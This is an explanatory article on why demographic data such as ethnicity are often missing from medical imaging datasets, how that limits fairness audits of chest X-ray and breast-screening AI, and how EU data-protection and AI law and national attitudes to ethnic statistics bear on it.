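# Missing demographic data in medical imaging datasets: EU privacy law and the duty to test AI for bias

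## What does a fairness audit of a screening model need to know about patients?

A fairness audit compares an AI system's error rates between groups of people. Researchers audit medical imaging software because a model that performs well on average can still perform worse for some patients, as published audits have found. The comparison depends on demographic attributes, which are facts such as age, sex, ethnicity or country of birth that sort patients into groups. Patients who share one or more attributes form a subgroup. Imaging datasets commonly record age, but European ones often lack ethnicity, partly because EU data-protection law treats it as sensitive. Yet under EU law on AI, developers of medical software are expected to look for bias.

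Breast cancer screening is a convenient example of what an audit needs. Programmes X-ray large numbers of mostly healthy women on a fixed schedule, and many cancers missed at a reading are diagnosed within a few years, so an auditor can eventually check the model's predictions against the women's outcomes.

### What a screening dataset holds

A screening mammogram normally consists of four X-ray images, two views of each breast. Hospitals store them in DICOM, the international standard format for medical images, which attaches a header to every image. The header has fields for the machine, the exposure settings and the patient, including the patient's age and sex. Hospitals do not have to fill in every field. Age, for example, is optional in the current edition of the standard, DICOM (2026). DICOM (2025) also has a field named "Ethnic Groups", which replaces a retired field and can hold several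 values for one patient.

The header does not show whether the woman had cancer. The dataset's curators get that information by linking the images to pathology and screening records. It takes time to accumulate because some cancers, called interval cancers, appear only between screening rounds.

The Malmö database M-BIG is an example from inside the EU. According to *Annotation and characterization of lesions in breast tomosynthesis images*, it holds about 500,000 examinations of 104,791 women, taken between 2004 and 2020. Part of it comes from a screening trial of 14,848 women. The trial's cases have at least two years of follow-up, which gives detailed data on interval cancers.

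How often ethnicity is recorded varies considerably, even within one database. Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, used data on 39,890 women from six centres in OPTIMAM, a British mammography database. Ethnicity was missing for 34.4% of them and entered as "not stated" for another 2.3%. Cushnan, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, used data on 26,000 women from two centres in the same database, and only 600 (about 2%) had no ethnicity entry. Recorded ethnicity is usually self-reported, so Goldring and colleagues treat the categories as somewhat uncertain.

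### How a model is tested, and the measures

Cushnan and colleagues, for example, ran a commercial cancer-detection tool, which they do not name, on the women's old mammograms and left out anyone whose images the vendor had already received. A woman counted as a positive case if doctors diagnosed breast cancer within 39 months of the mammogram. Of the 526 positive cases, 253 had a cancer found at that screening, 84 had an interval cancer, and 189 had a cancer found later, mostly at the next round. A woman counted as a negative case if her mammogram was read as normal and a follow-up mammogram at least 20 months later was also normal.

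For each woman the tool returned a yes or no. Behind that answer lies a cut-off, the operating point, above which the software flags the woman for recall. A low cut-off catches more cancers and recalls more healthy women. Cushnan and colleagues tested two, one matched to the human second readers and one that the vendor recommended, and the vendor's gave significantly higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Those two measures are:

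- sensitivity = cancers flagged ÷ all women with cancer
- specificity = healthy women not flagged ÷ all women without cancer

The sensitivity gap between groups A and B is the model's sensitivity in A minus its sensitivity in B at the same operating point. If the gap is 10 percentage points, the model misses 10 more of every 100 cancers in group B than in group A.

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), a benchmark for fairness methods in medical imaging, describes each case by an image x, a diagnosis y and a sensitive attribute s. The model predicts y from x. The auditor then checks whether the prediction depends on s among patients with the same diagnosis. For a yes-or-no tool, this means checking whether sensitivity and specificity are equal across groups. *MEDFAIR* measures the gap between groups in AUC, a score that summarises performance over all possible cut-offs. It also tracks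 performance for the worst-off group, because a developer can close the gap by making the model worse for everyone else.

An audit also needs a record of how advanced each cancer was. Groups with poorer access to care tend to be scanned later, when their disease is more advanced. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) point out in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* that advanced disease may be easier to detect. A model could then look equally sensitive in both groups while missing more tumours of the same stage in the group with poorer access. Tumour grade, which is one part of this record, was missing for 34.1% of the women with a malignant outcome in Goldring and colleagues' sample.

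### Why the gap needs group labels

Suppose a programme screens 50,000 women and 6 in 1,000 have cancer, for a total of 300 cancers. A minority group with the same cancer rate makes up 5% of the women screened, or 2,500 women with 15 cancers. The model finds 255 of the 300 cancers, an overall sensitivity of 85%.

The overall figure is a weighted average of the two groups' sensitivities:

overall sensitivity = 0.05 × minority sensitivity + 0.95 × majority sensitivity

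The overall detection rate of 85% doesn't determine the rate for each group. The model might have found all 15 of the minority's cancers and 240 of the other 285, making its detection rate about 16 points higher for the minority. Or it might have found none of the 15 and 255 of the 285, making the rate almost 90 points lower for the minority. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs a group label for each woman with cancer, some other information, or an assumption.

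The auditor can measure the sensitivity gap with group labels for only the 300 women with cancer, ignoring the other 49,700. Comparing specificity also requires labels for healthy women, but a sample of them would be enough.

### Fifteen cancers

Now give the auditor the labels. The model turns out to have found 12 of the minority's 15 cancers.

| Group | Women | Cancers | Found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
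|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 47,500 | 285 | 243 | 85% | 81% to 89% |
| Minority | 2,500 | 15 | 12 | 80% | 55% to 93% |

The interval, calculated here by Wilson's method (a standard method for proportions), gives the range of true sensitivities reasonably compatible with the count. For the minority, the model could be missing nearly half the cancers or very few. The observed gap is 5 points, with a 95% interval from about 8 points in the minority's favour to about 31 points against it. One more or one fewer detected cancer would change the minority's figure by almost 7 points. The audit therefore cannot show that the model is biased, and it falls far short of showing that the model is fair.

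Specificity is much easier to estimate because the minority has 2,485 women without cancer. That is enough to estimate a specificity of around 92% to within about one percentage point either way. An audit of this size could show with some confidence whether the model recalls too many of the group's healthy women, but would give very little evidence about whether it misses cancers in the group.

The precision of the estimate depends on the assumed cancer rate. Cushnan and colleagues, with their long follow-up, counted cancer in 2% of women. At that rate the minority would have 50 cancers, and a sensitivity of 80% would carry an interval of 67% to 89%, which is better but still wide. Estimating sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 cancers in the group. At 6 per 1,000, that means some 41,000 women from the minority, or a screened population of more than 800,000.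 Missing labels reduce precision further. If a third of the entries were blank at random, about 10 of the 15 cancers would remain usable.

Real datasets look much like the example. The 26,000 women in the British test included 622 recorded as Black, of whom 12 or 13 would be expected to have cancer at the overall rate. Cushnan and colleagues also assembled an "enriched" set, made up only of positive cases, from 2011 to 2020 at the same two centres. Of its 2,052 screening episodes, 38 came from Black women and 87 from Asian women. They conclude that subgroup analysis would need further sets enriched for the relevant groups. This is sensible, but curators can do it only if the records show which patients belong to those groups.

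With enough small groups, an audit will find some gap in performance even if the model treats them all alike. *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (2025), an audit of breast-MRI software, uses a common definition of the fairness gap, the difference between the best-performing and worst-performing groups. *FairLLaVA* (2026), on models that write about medical images, notes that a difference between two extremes has high variance by construction, and that small groups add to the noise. Cutting the larger groups down to the size of the smallest makes the comparison more even, but Ferrante and Echeveste warn that it can substantially reduce statistical power.

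*OpenBrain* (2026), a large release of labelled brain scans, makes no claim of demographic fairness because race was recorded too rarely to support claims about errors by subgroup. *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (2026), a breast-MRI competition, scored fairness by age, menopausal status and breast density, which breast-imaging records routinely include.

### The three laws

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs the processing of personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 9 prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including health data and data revealing racial or ethnic origin, unless a listed exception applies.

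The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to risk. It places its strictest duties, apart from outright bans, on "high-risk" systems, which include most diagnostic imaging software. Those duties address bias, among other risks. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

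The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) covers software with a medical purpose and has applied in full since 26 May 2021, according to Timelex's *Navigating Compliance Considerations Under the AI Act for AI-Driven Medical Devices*. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of member-state representatives, explains that a single product can fall under both the MDR and the AI Act (MDCG, 2025).

A mammogram linked to an identifiable woman is special category data because it concerns her health. Her ethnicity is special category data in its own right, while her age and sex are ordinary personal data. How the law treats this information therefore depends largely on whether anyone can still identify her.

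Pseudonymised data carry a code in place of the name, and someone keeps the key separately. They remain personal data for anyone able to link them back to the person. SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025) reported that European regulators restated this point in January 2025. The GDPR does not apply to anonymised data, from which no one can identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the GDPR, says in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, that the chance of identification need not be zero but must be insignificant in reality.

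Whether data count as personal can depend on who holds them. In one of the Board's examples, a hospital passes extracts from patient records, which do not identify anyone by themselves, to an independent research institute. Whether the institute holds personal data depends on what it could find out, even though the hospital can still recognise its patients. Several ordinary attributes can also single a person out in combination. A woman from a small minority, with a rare tumour and a known age, is easier to pick out than most, so the people whose results are hardest to audit may also be the hardest to anonymise. The definition of personal data could still change. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that governments were entering negotiations on a separate package of GDPR amendments with the aim of keeping the present definition.

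To measure whether a screening model misses more cancers in an ethnic minority, an auditor needs to know the ethnicity of the women who had cancer. The GDPR prohibits processing that information unless an exception applies. The AI Act will require providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems and put them on the market, to have practices for detecting and correcting bias. Since July 2026, its Article 4a has allowed providers and others to use special category data, including ethnicity, for that purpose under six conditions. A hospital can anonymise its records and share them without the GDPR applying, but if it removes ethnicity in the process, nobody who receives them can directly compute the difference in missed cancers between ethnic groups.

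## What differences between groups have audits of imaging AI found?

Audits of chest X-ray models have found large gaps between age groups and usually smaller ones between racial groups and between the sexes. Audits of breast-screening software have mostly found small gaps or none. Almost all the results by race or ethnicity come from American and British hospitals. Researchers disagree about what a measured gap means, and much of that argument began with one American study of chest X-rays.

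### The 2021 underdiagnosis study

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three American collections of chest X-rays, containing a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. One label the models learned to predict was "no finding", meaning that the image shows no disease. The researchers measured how often a model gave this label to patients who were ill, which they called the underdiagnosis rate. A hospital that used such a model to prioritise patients would put these patients at the back of the queue.

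In MIMIC-CXR, the collection from a Boston hospital, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. For example, Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women. Only the Boston collection included race and insurance data at the time, so the racial finding rests on one hospital. In the collection from the US National Institutes of Health, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates instead, though the over-80 estimate used only 37 images.

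The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, since random errors would have raised both rates. But a cut-off too strict for one group's scores would produce the same pattern, and much of the later dispute is about this possibility.

The reference diagnoses were another weak point. Software had extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned that both the software and the radiologists might be less accurate for some groups. *CheXclusion* (2020), a forerunner of the study, had called labels extracted this way "silver" at best.

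Later work confirmed part of the finding with better labels. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with their reports. They compared it with three radiologists on 666 images from Stanford's CheXpert collection. For all three conditions in the main comparison, the rate of missed disease differed more between groups for the model than for the radiologists. Other radiologists had labelled the images by hand, so errors in report-reading software can't explain that result. The racial comparison is weak, though, because Black patients supply only about 5% of CheXpert's images. A test set with the same mix would contain about 36 images of them, including those without the disease.

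### What can produce a gap

The simplest explanation is model failure, in which the model is worse at distinguishing ill from healthy patients in one group, perhaps because its training data included few examples from that group. The review *Applications and implementation of generative artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* describes a study that points to this explanation. Puyol-Antón and colleagues tested a model that outlines the heart on MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large British research database. The model was less accurate for minority ethnic groups, and race remained the main factor after the researchers controlled for confounders. The database was balanced by sex but not by ethnicity.

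A gap between groups can also arise because their mix of diseases differs. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) raised this objection to the 2021 study in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*. In CheXpert, "no finding" applies to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, but to 14% to 21% of women under 40. A model trained on these data will be more inclined to classify younger patients as healthy, so using one cut-off for everybody will miss more disease among them. If the link between image and disease is the same in every group, developers can correct the gap by reweighting the training data or adjusting the cut-off.

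Scanners and technique differ between groups too. Staff usually X-ray patients from the front if they are too ill to stand, and from behind otherwise. Lotter reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by choosing a separate cut-off for each view, without using race (reviewed in Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*). *RadDiff* (2026) likewise attributes a model's underdiagnosis of Asian patients, relative to White patients, to contextual cues in the images rather than anatomy. In mammography, AI performance also differs between machines, as *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found in 22,673 examinations on Siemens, Philips and GE machines. If the clinics that serve a minority mostly use one manufacturer's machines, an audit could mistake a difference between machines for a difference between groups of women.

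Unequal accuracy of the reference diagnosis is the hardest cause to detect. Suppose two groups each have 100 ill patients and 100 healthy ones, and a model flags 90 of the ill and 10 of the healthy in each group. The records are correct in group A, but in group B doctors missed 20 of the ill patients and recorded them as healthy. The model flags 18 of those 20, and these count as false alarms in the audit. Measured specificity is then 77% in group B and 90% in group A, although the model performs equally well in both.

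Suppose a second model has learned from such records to miss the same 20 patients. It flags 72 of the 80 whom doctors recorded as ill, so its measured sensitivity in group B is still 90%. The audit therefore finds no shortfall, even though the model's true sensitivity is 72%.

Bernhardt and colleagues' main objection is that the 2021 study drew its training and test images from the same records, which could make an unfair model look fair or the reverse. They argue that this design could not show whether the models were fair. The objection is weaker for breast screening, where auditors can use biopsy results. But only women who come back have biopsies and follow-up examinations, and the share who return may differ between groups.

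### Ranking and cut-off

Lotfinia and colleagues, a German team, tried to separate some of these explanations. They built 133 models on 13 public image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers), using more than 700,000 images. For each group, they measured each model's AUC, which reflects how well it ranks ill patients above healthy ones, and its error rates when the same cut-off was used for everyone. If only the error rates differ between groups, changing the cut-off may be enough, but if the ranking is worse in one group, the developer needs a better model.

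Of the 133 models, 117 read chest X-rays. The racial gap in AUC was statistically significant in 40 of them when all hospitals were pooled, but in none when the Boston hospital and Stanford were analyzed separately. In one pooled example, a model for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, raised false alarms on 34 of every 100 images of Asian patients without the condition, compared with 11 of every 100 for Hispanic patients. But all the Hispanic patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so the comparison is partly between two hospitals.

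Racial gaps in false alarms persisted within each hospital. In Boston, they were significant in 107 of the 117 models, and the median gap between the highest and lowest racial group was 12 false alarms per 100 images without the disease. At Stanford, they were significant in 54 models, and the median gap was 6 per 100. A significant gap remained in 88 models among patients of similar age who had the same X-ray view at the same hospital. Training the encoders on equal numbers from each racial group did not remove the pattern.

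So differences in age and view do not fully explain the racial gaps, and it is sensible to check the cut-off first. The zeros are weaker evidence against model failure than they appear, because the typical test in Boston could reliably detect only AUC gaps above about 0.08, a large difference. The study's labels also come mostly from reports, so unequal diagnosis remains possible.

Setting a separate cut-off for each group, the obvious remedy, raises practical problems. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that cut-offs for small groups are unreliable, that the number of cut-offs multiplies when groups overlap, and that people do not describe their own race consistently. A hospital would also have to know each patient's group whenever it used the software, whereas an auditor needs the labels only for a test set. Lotter's adjustment by X-ray view does not require knowing the patient's group,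 but it helps only where the view causes the gap.

### Gaps that change between hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on the Boston images, varying the diagnosis, the demographic attribute and the training method. The gap in the rate of missed disease between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 reached 30 percentage points. In tests on eye images, the gap for retinopathy, a disease of the retina, was 43 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, and 3 points between the sexes. On skin images, the gaps by age and sex were below 2 points.

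Several training methods closed the chest X-ray gaps on new images from Boston with little loss of accuracy. The researchers then tested the same models on images from other hospitals. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was less consistent across hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another 3, models with smaller gaps in Boston also tended to have smaller gaps elsewhere, but only weakly.

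At Stanford, one "no finding" model wrongly declared ill women and ill men healthy at practically the same rate. When the model was moved to Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and only 0.8 for men, leaving a significant gap of 3.2 points. The model would have passed an audit at Stanford despite the gap in Boston.

PadChest, one of the external collections, comes from a hospital in Alicante, Spain, and records age and sex but not race. Yang and colleagues could therefore follow racial gaps only from Boston to Stanford, and the German team had to use the same two hospitals for its racial comparisons.

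PadChest gives some evidence about sex and age inside the EU. The 2025 study of CheXzero by Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings in 39,053 PadChest images that physicians had labelled by hand. The rate of missed findings differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 findings, and between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 by more than 20 points for 45. The most extreme figures deserve caution. The largest gap by sex, 24.1 points for multiple nodules, rests on only 102 images showing them, and the published interval of 22.5 to 26.0 looks much too narrow for so few. If those images were split evenly between the sexes, the uncertainty would be more than 10 points either way.

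### Breast screening in Britain

*Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) reports ARIES, one of the largest audits of breast-screening AI by subgroup. ARIES used 306,839 examinations of 236,739 women from three English centres between 2017 and 2021. North London supplied 189,257 examinations, North and East Devon 65,839, and Gateshead 51,743. Only North London supplied ethnicity data, which it collects as standard procedure. Ethnicity was missing for 16.7% of North London's examinations and 48.6% of examinations across the whole study.

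English screening uses double reading, in which two people read each mammogram. The researchers simulated two ways of using a commercial AI system as the second reader. In the first, the AI's reading replaced the second reader's whenever it agreed with the first reader's. In the second, it did so only when both found no reason to recall the woman. A human second reader handled all other cases. The table gives the cancers detected per 1,000 examinations.

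| Group | Two human readers | AI counts whenever it agrees | AI counts only for "no recall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| 60 and over | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Less dense breasts | 7.6 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Denser breasts | 8.9 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| White | 9.9 | 9.6 | 9.7 |
| Non-White | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Both arrangements passed a non-inferiority test in every group, which is good evidence against a relative fall of more than 5%. The share of recalled women who had cancer rose in every group, and human reading work fell by about 40%. Oberije and colleagues conclude that the AI preserved existing differences between groups without widening them.

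This result is useful, but it does not establish equal sensitivity. A detection rate depends on how many women have cancer as well as how many cancers the readers find, so the figures of 9.9 and 8.0 do not show that the programme misses more cancers in non-White women. The human readers also make up for some of the AI's mistakes in the simulation, which counts a cancer as lost only if the AI and the first reader both miss it and the second reader would have caught it. Because the data are historical, the figures also leave out any cancers that the AI would have caught but both readers missed.

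The non-White group is also broad. Of its 65,060 examinations, 33,505 were from Asian women, 19,273 from Black women and 12,282 from women of mixed or other ethnicity. At 8 detected cancers per 1,000 examinations, Black women would have had about 150, so a problem specific to them could go unnoticed in the combined figure.

When the researchers ran the AI alone on the mammograms of women who later had interval cancers, it flagged 41.2% of them. The share ranged from 33.3% to 46.8% across centres and subgroups and was highest for dense breasts. The estimates by ethnicity were less certain because North London had only 158 interval cancers. The researchers included staff of Kheiron Medical Technologies and of DeepHealth, which supplies the system.

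### Studies that found little or no gap

*Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* (Khara, Trivedi and colleagues, 2024) examined a different task, grading breast density. Dense breast tissue raises cancer risk and can hide tumours, and radiologists grade the amount of it in four classes. The study used 69,697 examinations of 23,057 women from Emory University's hospitals in Atlanta. One model was trained only on Black women's examinations, another only on White women's, and a third on both. All three then graded the same test set, which also included 3,584 examinations of Asian women, a group absent from the training data.

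The model trained on both groups agreed with the radiologists' density grade for 81.9% of examinations of Black women, 83.0% for White women and 82.2% for Asian women. For the model trained only on White women, the figures were 80.2%, 82.0% and 81.7%. Unequal representation in training therefore does not always produce a large gap, even though a separate model could predict a woman's race from her mammogram. Khara and colleagues report that the groups were equivalent within 2 percentage points, but the intervals around the Asian and White figures allow for a slightly larger difference. The study also compared the models with radiologists' grades, which vary considerably between readers, and accurate density grading does not show that a model finds cancer equally well.

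The most informative null result for cancer detection also comes from Emory. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues, 2025) tested software made by Lunit on 163,449 screening examinations. Tomosynthesis is a form of mammography that builds a layered, three-dimensional image. The software found 73% of 1,368 screen-detected cancers, and its performance did not differ significantly by race, ethnicity or age. It performed worse on non-invasive cancers, calcifications and dense breasts.

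The study included 653 cancers in Black women and 619 in White women, enough to estimate the sensitivity gap between them to within about 5 points, which is unusually precise. The result is encouraging because only 4% of the patients in the software's training data were Black. The study included just 61 cancers in Asian women and 27 in Hispanic women. A sensitivity of 73% among 61 cancers has a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 83%, so the study provides little evidence about those groups. The main calculation also excluded interval cancers, and some of the authors worked for Lunit.

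Other models have done less well on Emory's images. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) found that Black women flagged by a detection model were less likely to have cancer than other flagged women, even though Black women in the data had an above-average cancer rate. The model probably raised more false alarms for Black women, much as in the chest X-ray studies. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports weaker performance for Asian and Pacific Islander women on a task that imitates the radiologist's overall assessment. Finding no difference between groups with one product therefore doesn't show that another product is unbiased, even at the same hospitals.

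Some studies find no difference between groups but are too small to rule one out. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* (Mathur, McNally and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference by race, ethnicity or age among 202 women in New York. The software missed only two cancers in total, far too few to reveal a moderate gap in sensitivity, and the researchers call for larger studies.

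### The Swedish trial

The strongest recent evidence from the EU is MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports its main results. The trial assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both arms.

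Gommers and colleagues found that the improvement in sensitivity with AI was consistent across ages and breast densities, and appeared for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules. Among women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). Even with AI, sensitivity in this group was about 9 points below the overall figure, so a larger share of its cancers was missed.

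The trial did not collect data on race or ethnicity, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, according to the oncology news site ecancer. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* noted that this prevented any analysis of performance in diverse populations.

### How far the results apply in the EU

Foreign audits are good evidence that gaps can occur and of how they arise. A single cut-off, a different X-ray view or an inaccurate reference diagnosis can distort results in a European hospital as easily as in an American one. The size of a gap is much less likely to hold from one hospital to another. The median racial gap in false alarms was twice as large in Boston as at Stanford, and the gap between women and men changed when a model moved between those two hospitals. The effect of breast density can even reverse. In *Detecting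 and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, sensitivity was higher for the densest breasts than for the least dense at Emory, but fell with density in a second American dataset.

Demographic categories also differ between countries. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cautioned that their findings might not hold where racial identity or health insurance works differently. American records have traditionally counted people of North African descent as White, so an American audit cannot measure how software performs for women of Moroccan descent in France or the Netherlands. "Asian" covers a different mix of people in London than in Atlanta.

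British screening is the closer comparison for a programme like Sweden's, because both use two readers as standard. ARIES therefore gives a European programme some reason to expect that adding this AI system in the same role would not greatly widen existing differences between groups. It cannot show that the system finds cancer equally well in that programme's own minorities, with its machines and cut-off.

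## Why is demographic information missing from imaging datasets?

Most public imaging datasets leave out patients' ethnicity, and many leave out age and sex as well. EU data-protection law can explain only part of this, because the same information is missing from datasets in countries where EU law does not apply, and some of the missing attributes are ones the law does not treat as sensitive. Demographic information may be missing because the hospital never asked for it, because national rules or custom discouraged asking, because an ethics board or data-protection officer refused permission to use it, or because a curator deleted it before release.

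### How much is missing

The difference in how often datasets include each attribute is largest for skin images. Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, counted 106,950 images in 21 open datasets. The datasets included age for 76.4% of the images and sex for 77.5%, but ethnicity for only 1.3%. They included skin type, on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, for 2.1%.

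That 1.3% is 1,415 images, all from one Brazilian collection. The only other dataset with information on ethnicity was a Dutch one, described as having 170 images, all of White patients. So no European dataset in the review allowed a comparison between ethnic groups. Two Portuguese datasets included skin type, which a doctor can assess without asking about origin. However, only 11 of the 2,436 images with a known skin type showed either of the two darkest types. A newer review, *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, found skin-tone labels in three of 35 public datasets.

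Public eye-imaging datasets often lack even basic demographic data. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging*, examined 94 open datasets, 34 of them from Europe. Of the 94, 74% had no demographic data, not even a summary such as the average age, although 85% named the camera or its manufacturer.

In a table of nine mammography research datasets, Goldring and colleagues mark age as available in four and ethnicity in two. All five large public chest X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used include age and sex, but only two include race.

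Commercial products are not much better documented. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covered 36 approved products that analyse eye images, 35 of them approved in the EU. The published evaluations drew on 192 datasets, about a fifth of which included ethnicity data. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 validation studies of radiology products. Only 45 studies gave the racial or ethnic mix of the patients, and only eight gave both the number of patients and the product's performance for each group.

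| Review | What it counted | Age | Sex | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 106,950 skin images | 76.4% | 77.5% | 1.3% |
| Khan and colleagues | 94 eye-image datasets | under 20% | under 20% | under 20% |
| Ong and colleagues | 192 datasets behind approved eye products | 52% | 51% | 21% |
| Walston and colleagues | 545 studies of radiology products | 14% | 81% | 8% |

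The rows are not strictly comparable. Wen and colleagues counted images that each carried a label, while Khan and colleagues counted a dataset as reporting an attribute even if it gave only a summary figure. Walston and colleagues counted age only if a study divided its patients into age groups, and they excluded single-sex studies, such as those on breast or prostate images, from their figure for sex. A manufacturer may also hold attributes that it did not publish. Still, race or ethnicity is the least reported attribute in every row where the reviewers gave separate figures. In Walston and colleagues' sample, newer studies were no more likely than older ones to report it.

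The gap is avoidable. *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets* found ethnicity data in 12 of 24 datasets, not all of which contain images.

### A European repository that checked for fairness

INCISIVE, an EU-funded project, built a repository of images and clinical data on breast, lung, colorectal and prostate cancer from hospitals in several European countries. Tsave, Kosvyra and colleagues (2025) describe how the project checked the data before developers used them in *A Multi-Dimensional Framework for Data Quality Assurance in Cancer Imaging Repositories*. One check was for fairness, which they define as balanced representation of key demographic and clinical subgroups.

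The check covered sex, age, cancer type and cancer grade, but not ethnicity, which the paper mentions only as one of the details that de-identification may remove. A dataset could therefore do well on the check even if every patient came from the same ethnic group.

The check still revealed gaps in the attributes it included. There were very few younger patients, and one set of lung cancer cases had 19 men and one woman. Most hospitals had left out the grade of lung cancers. But the check covered only who is in the data, and good representation does not show that a model works equally well for each group. A repository needs demographic labels to test for that as well as to measure representation.

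### Attributes that nobody recorded

Goldring and colleagues' sample of British mammograms gives the best evidence on which attributes get recorded, because it covers several attributes for the same women. Of the 39,890 women, 16 had no recorded age, 10,095 had no measure of neighbourhood deprivation, and 13,713 had no recorded ethnicity. A screening programme needs a woman's age to schedule her invitation, but it can operate without a record of her ethnicity.

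The same law applied to all these centres. Britain kept the GDPR's rules on special category data when it left the EU, and even under those rules its health service has standard ethnic categories. Yet the ethnicity entry was blank far more often in this sample than in Cushnan and colleagues' sample from the same database, and only one of the three English centres in the ARIES audit supplied ethnicity at all. Local routine explains these differences much better than the law does.

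Fields that are not especially sensitive also go missing. INCISIVE gave its hospitals templates with mandatory fields and counted a patient's record as complete only if these were filled in and the required images were present. Between 36% and 68% of records were complete, depending on the cancer and the phase of the project. Many patients had no follow-up yet, and some information was not in the hospital's electronic records. Goldring and colleagues found that the header field for breast implants was filled in inconsistently, although an implant is plainly visible on the image.

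Another reason is that some datasets were built for tasks that don't require demographic information. DRIVE, a Dutch set of 40 retinal photographs, became popular because experts had carefully traced the blood vessels in it. Researchers can use it to train vessel-tracing software without knowing who the patients were. The missing information becomes a problem when other people reuse such images to develop a diagnostic product. Wen and colleagues suggest that curators also lack time, approvals and an agreed standard for what to report.

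If the hospital never asked patients for a demographic attribute, changing the rules on data sharing will not make it available. The hospital would have to contact the patients, link its records to another source that has the information, or start recording it for new patients.

### Ethnic statistics in France, Germany and Sweden

EU law does not prevent a country from collecting ethnic statistics. Ireland and Romania ask about ethnicity in their censuses. France, Germany and Sweden do not, so hospitals there have no official list of categories to adopt and no population figures to compare their patients with.

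France has the most explicit legal barrier. Article 1 of its constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion. In November 2007, the Constitutional Council struck down a provision on studies of the diversity of people's origins (decision 2007-557 DC). It held that such studies may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. French surveys therefore record where people and their parents were born and what nationality they had.

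Opposition to ethnic statistics in France stems partly from the Second World War, when the Vichy government registered Jews and the police used the files to arrest them. Opponents also argue that official categories would strengthen the divisions they are meant to measure. The demographer Patrick Simon argued in *The Choice of Ignorance* (2008) that without the data, the state cannot detect discrimination or show that it is declining. The Council's ruling concerned studies of diversity and did not decide whether a hospital may record a patient's ethnicity for a medical reason.

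Germany's official statistics record "migration background" instead of ethnicity. Under the statistical office's long-standing definition, a person has a migration background if they or at least one parent did not acquire German citizenship at birth. The category groups together people with Polish, Turkish and Ghanaian parents, and leaves out a Black German whose parents were both German citizens from birth. In the 1939 census, the Nazis asked how many of a person's grandparents were Jewish. They also registered and murdered Sinti and Roma, and organisations of German Sinti and Roma still oppose ethnic data collection. Other minority organisations want more data. In 2020 two of them ran the Afrozensus, a voluntary survey of people of African descent in Germany, because no official source covered their experience.

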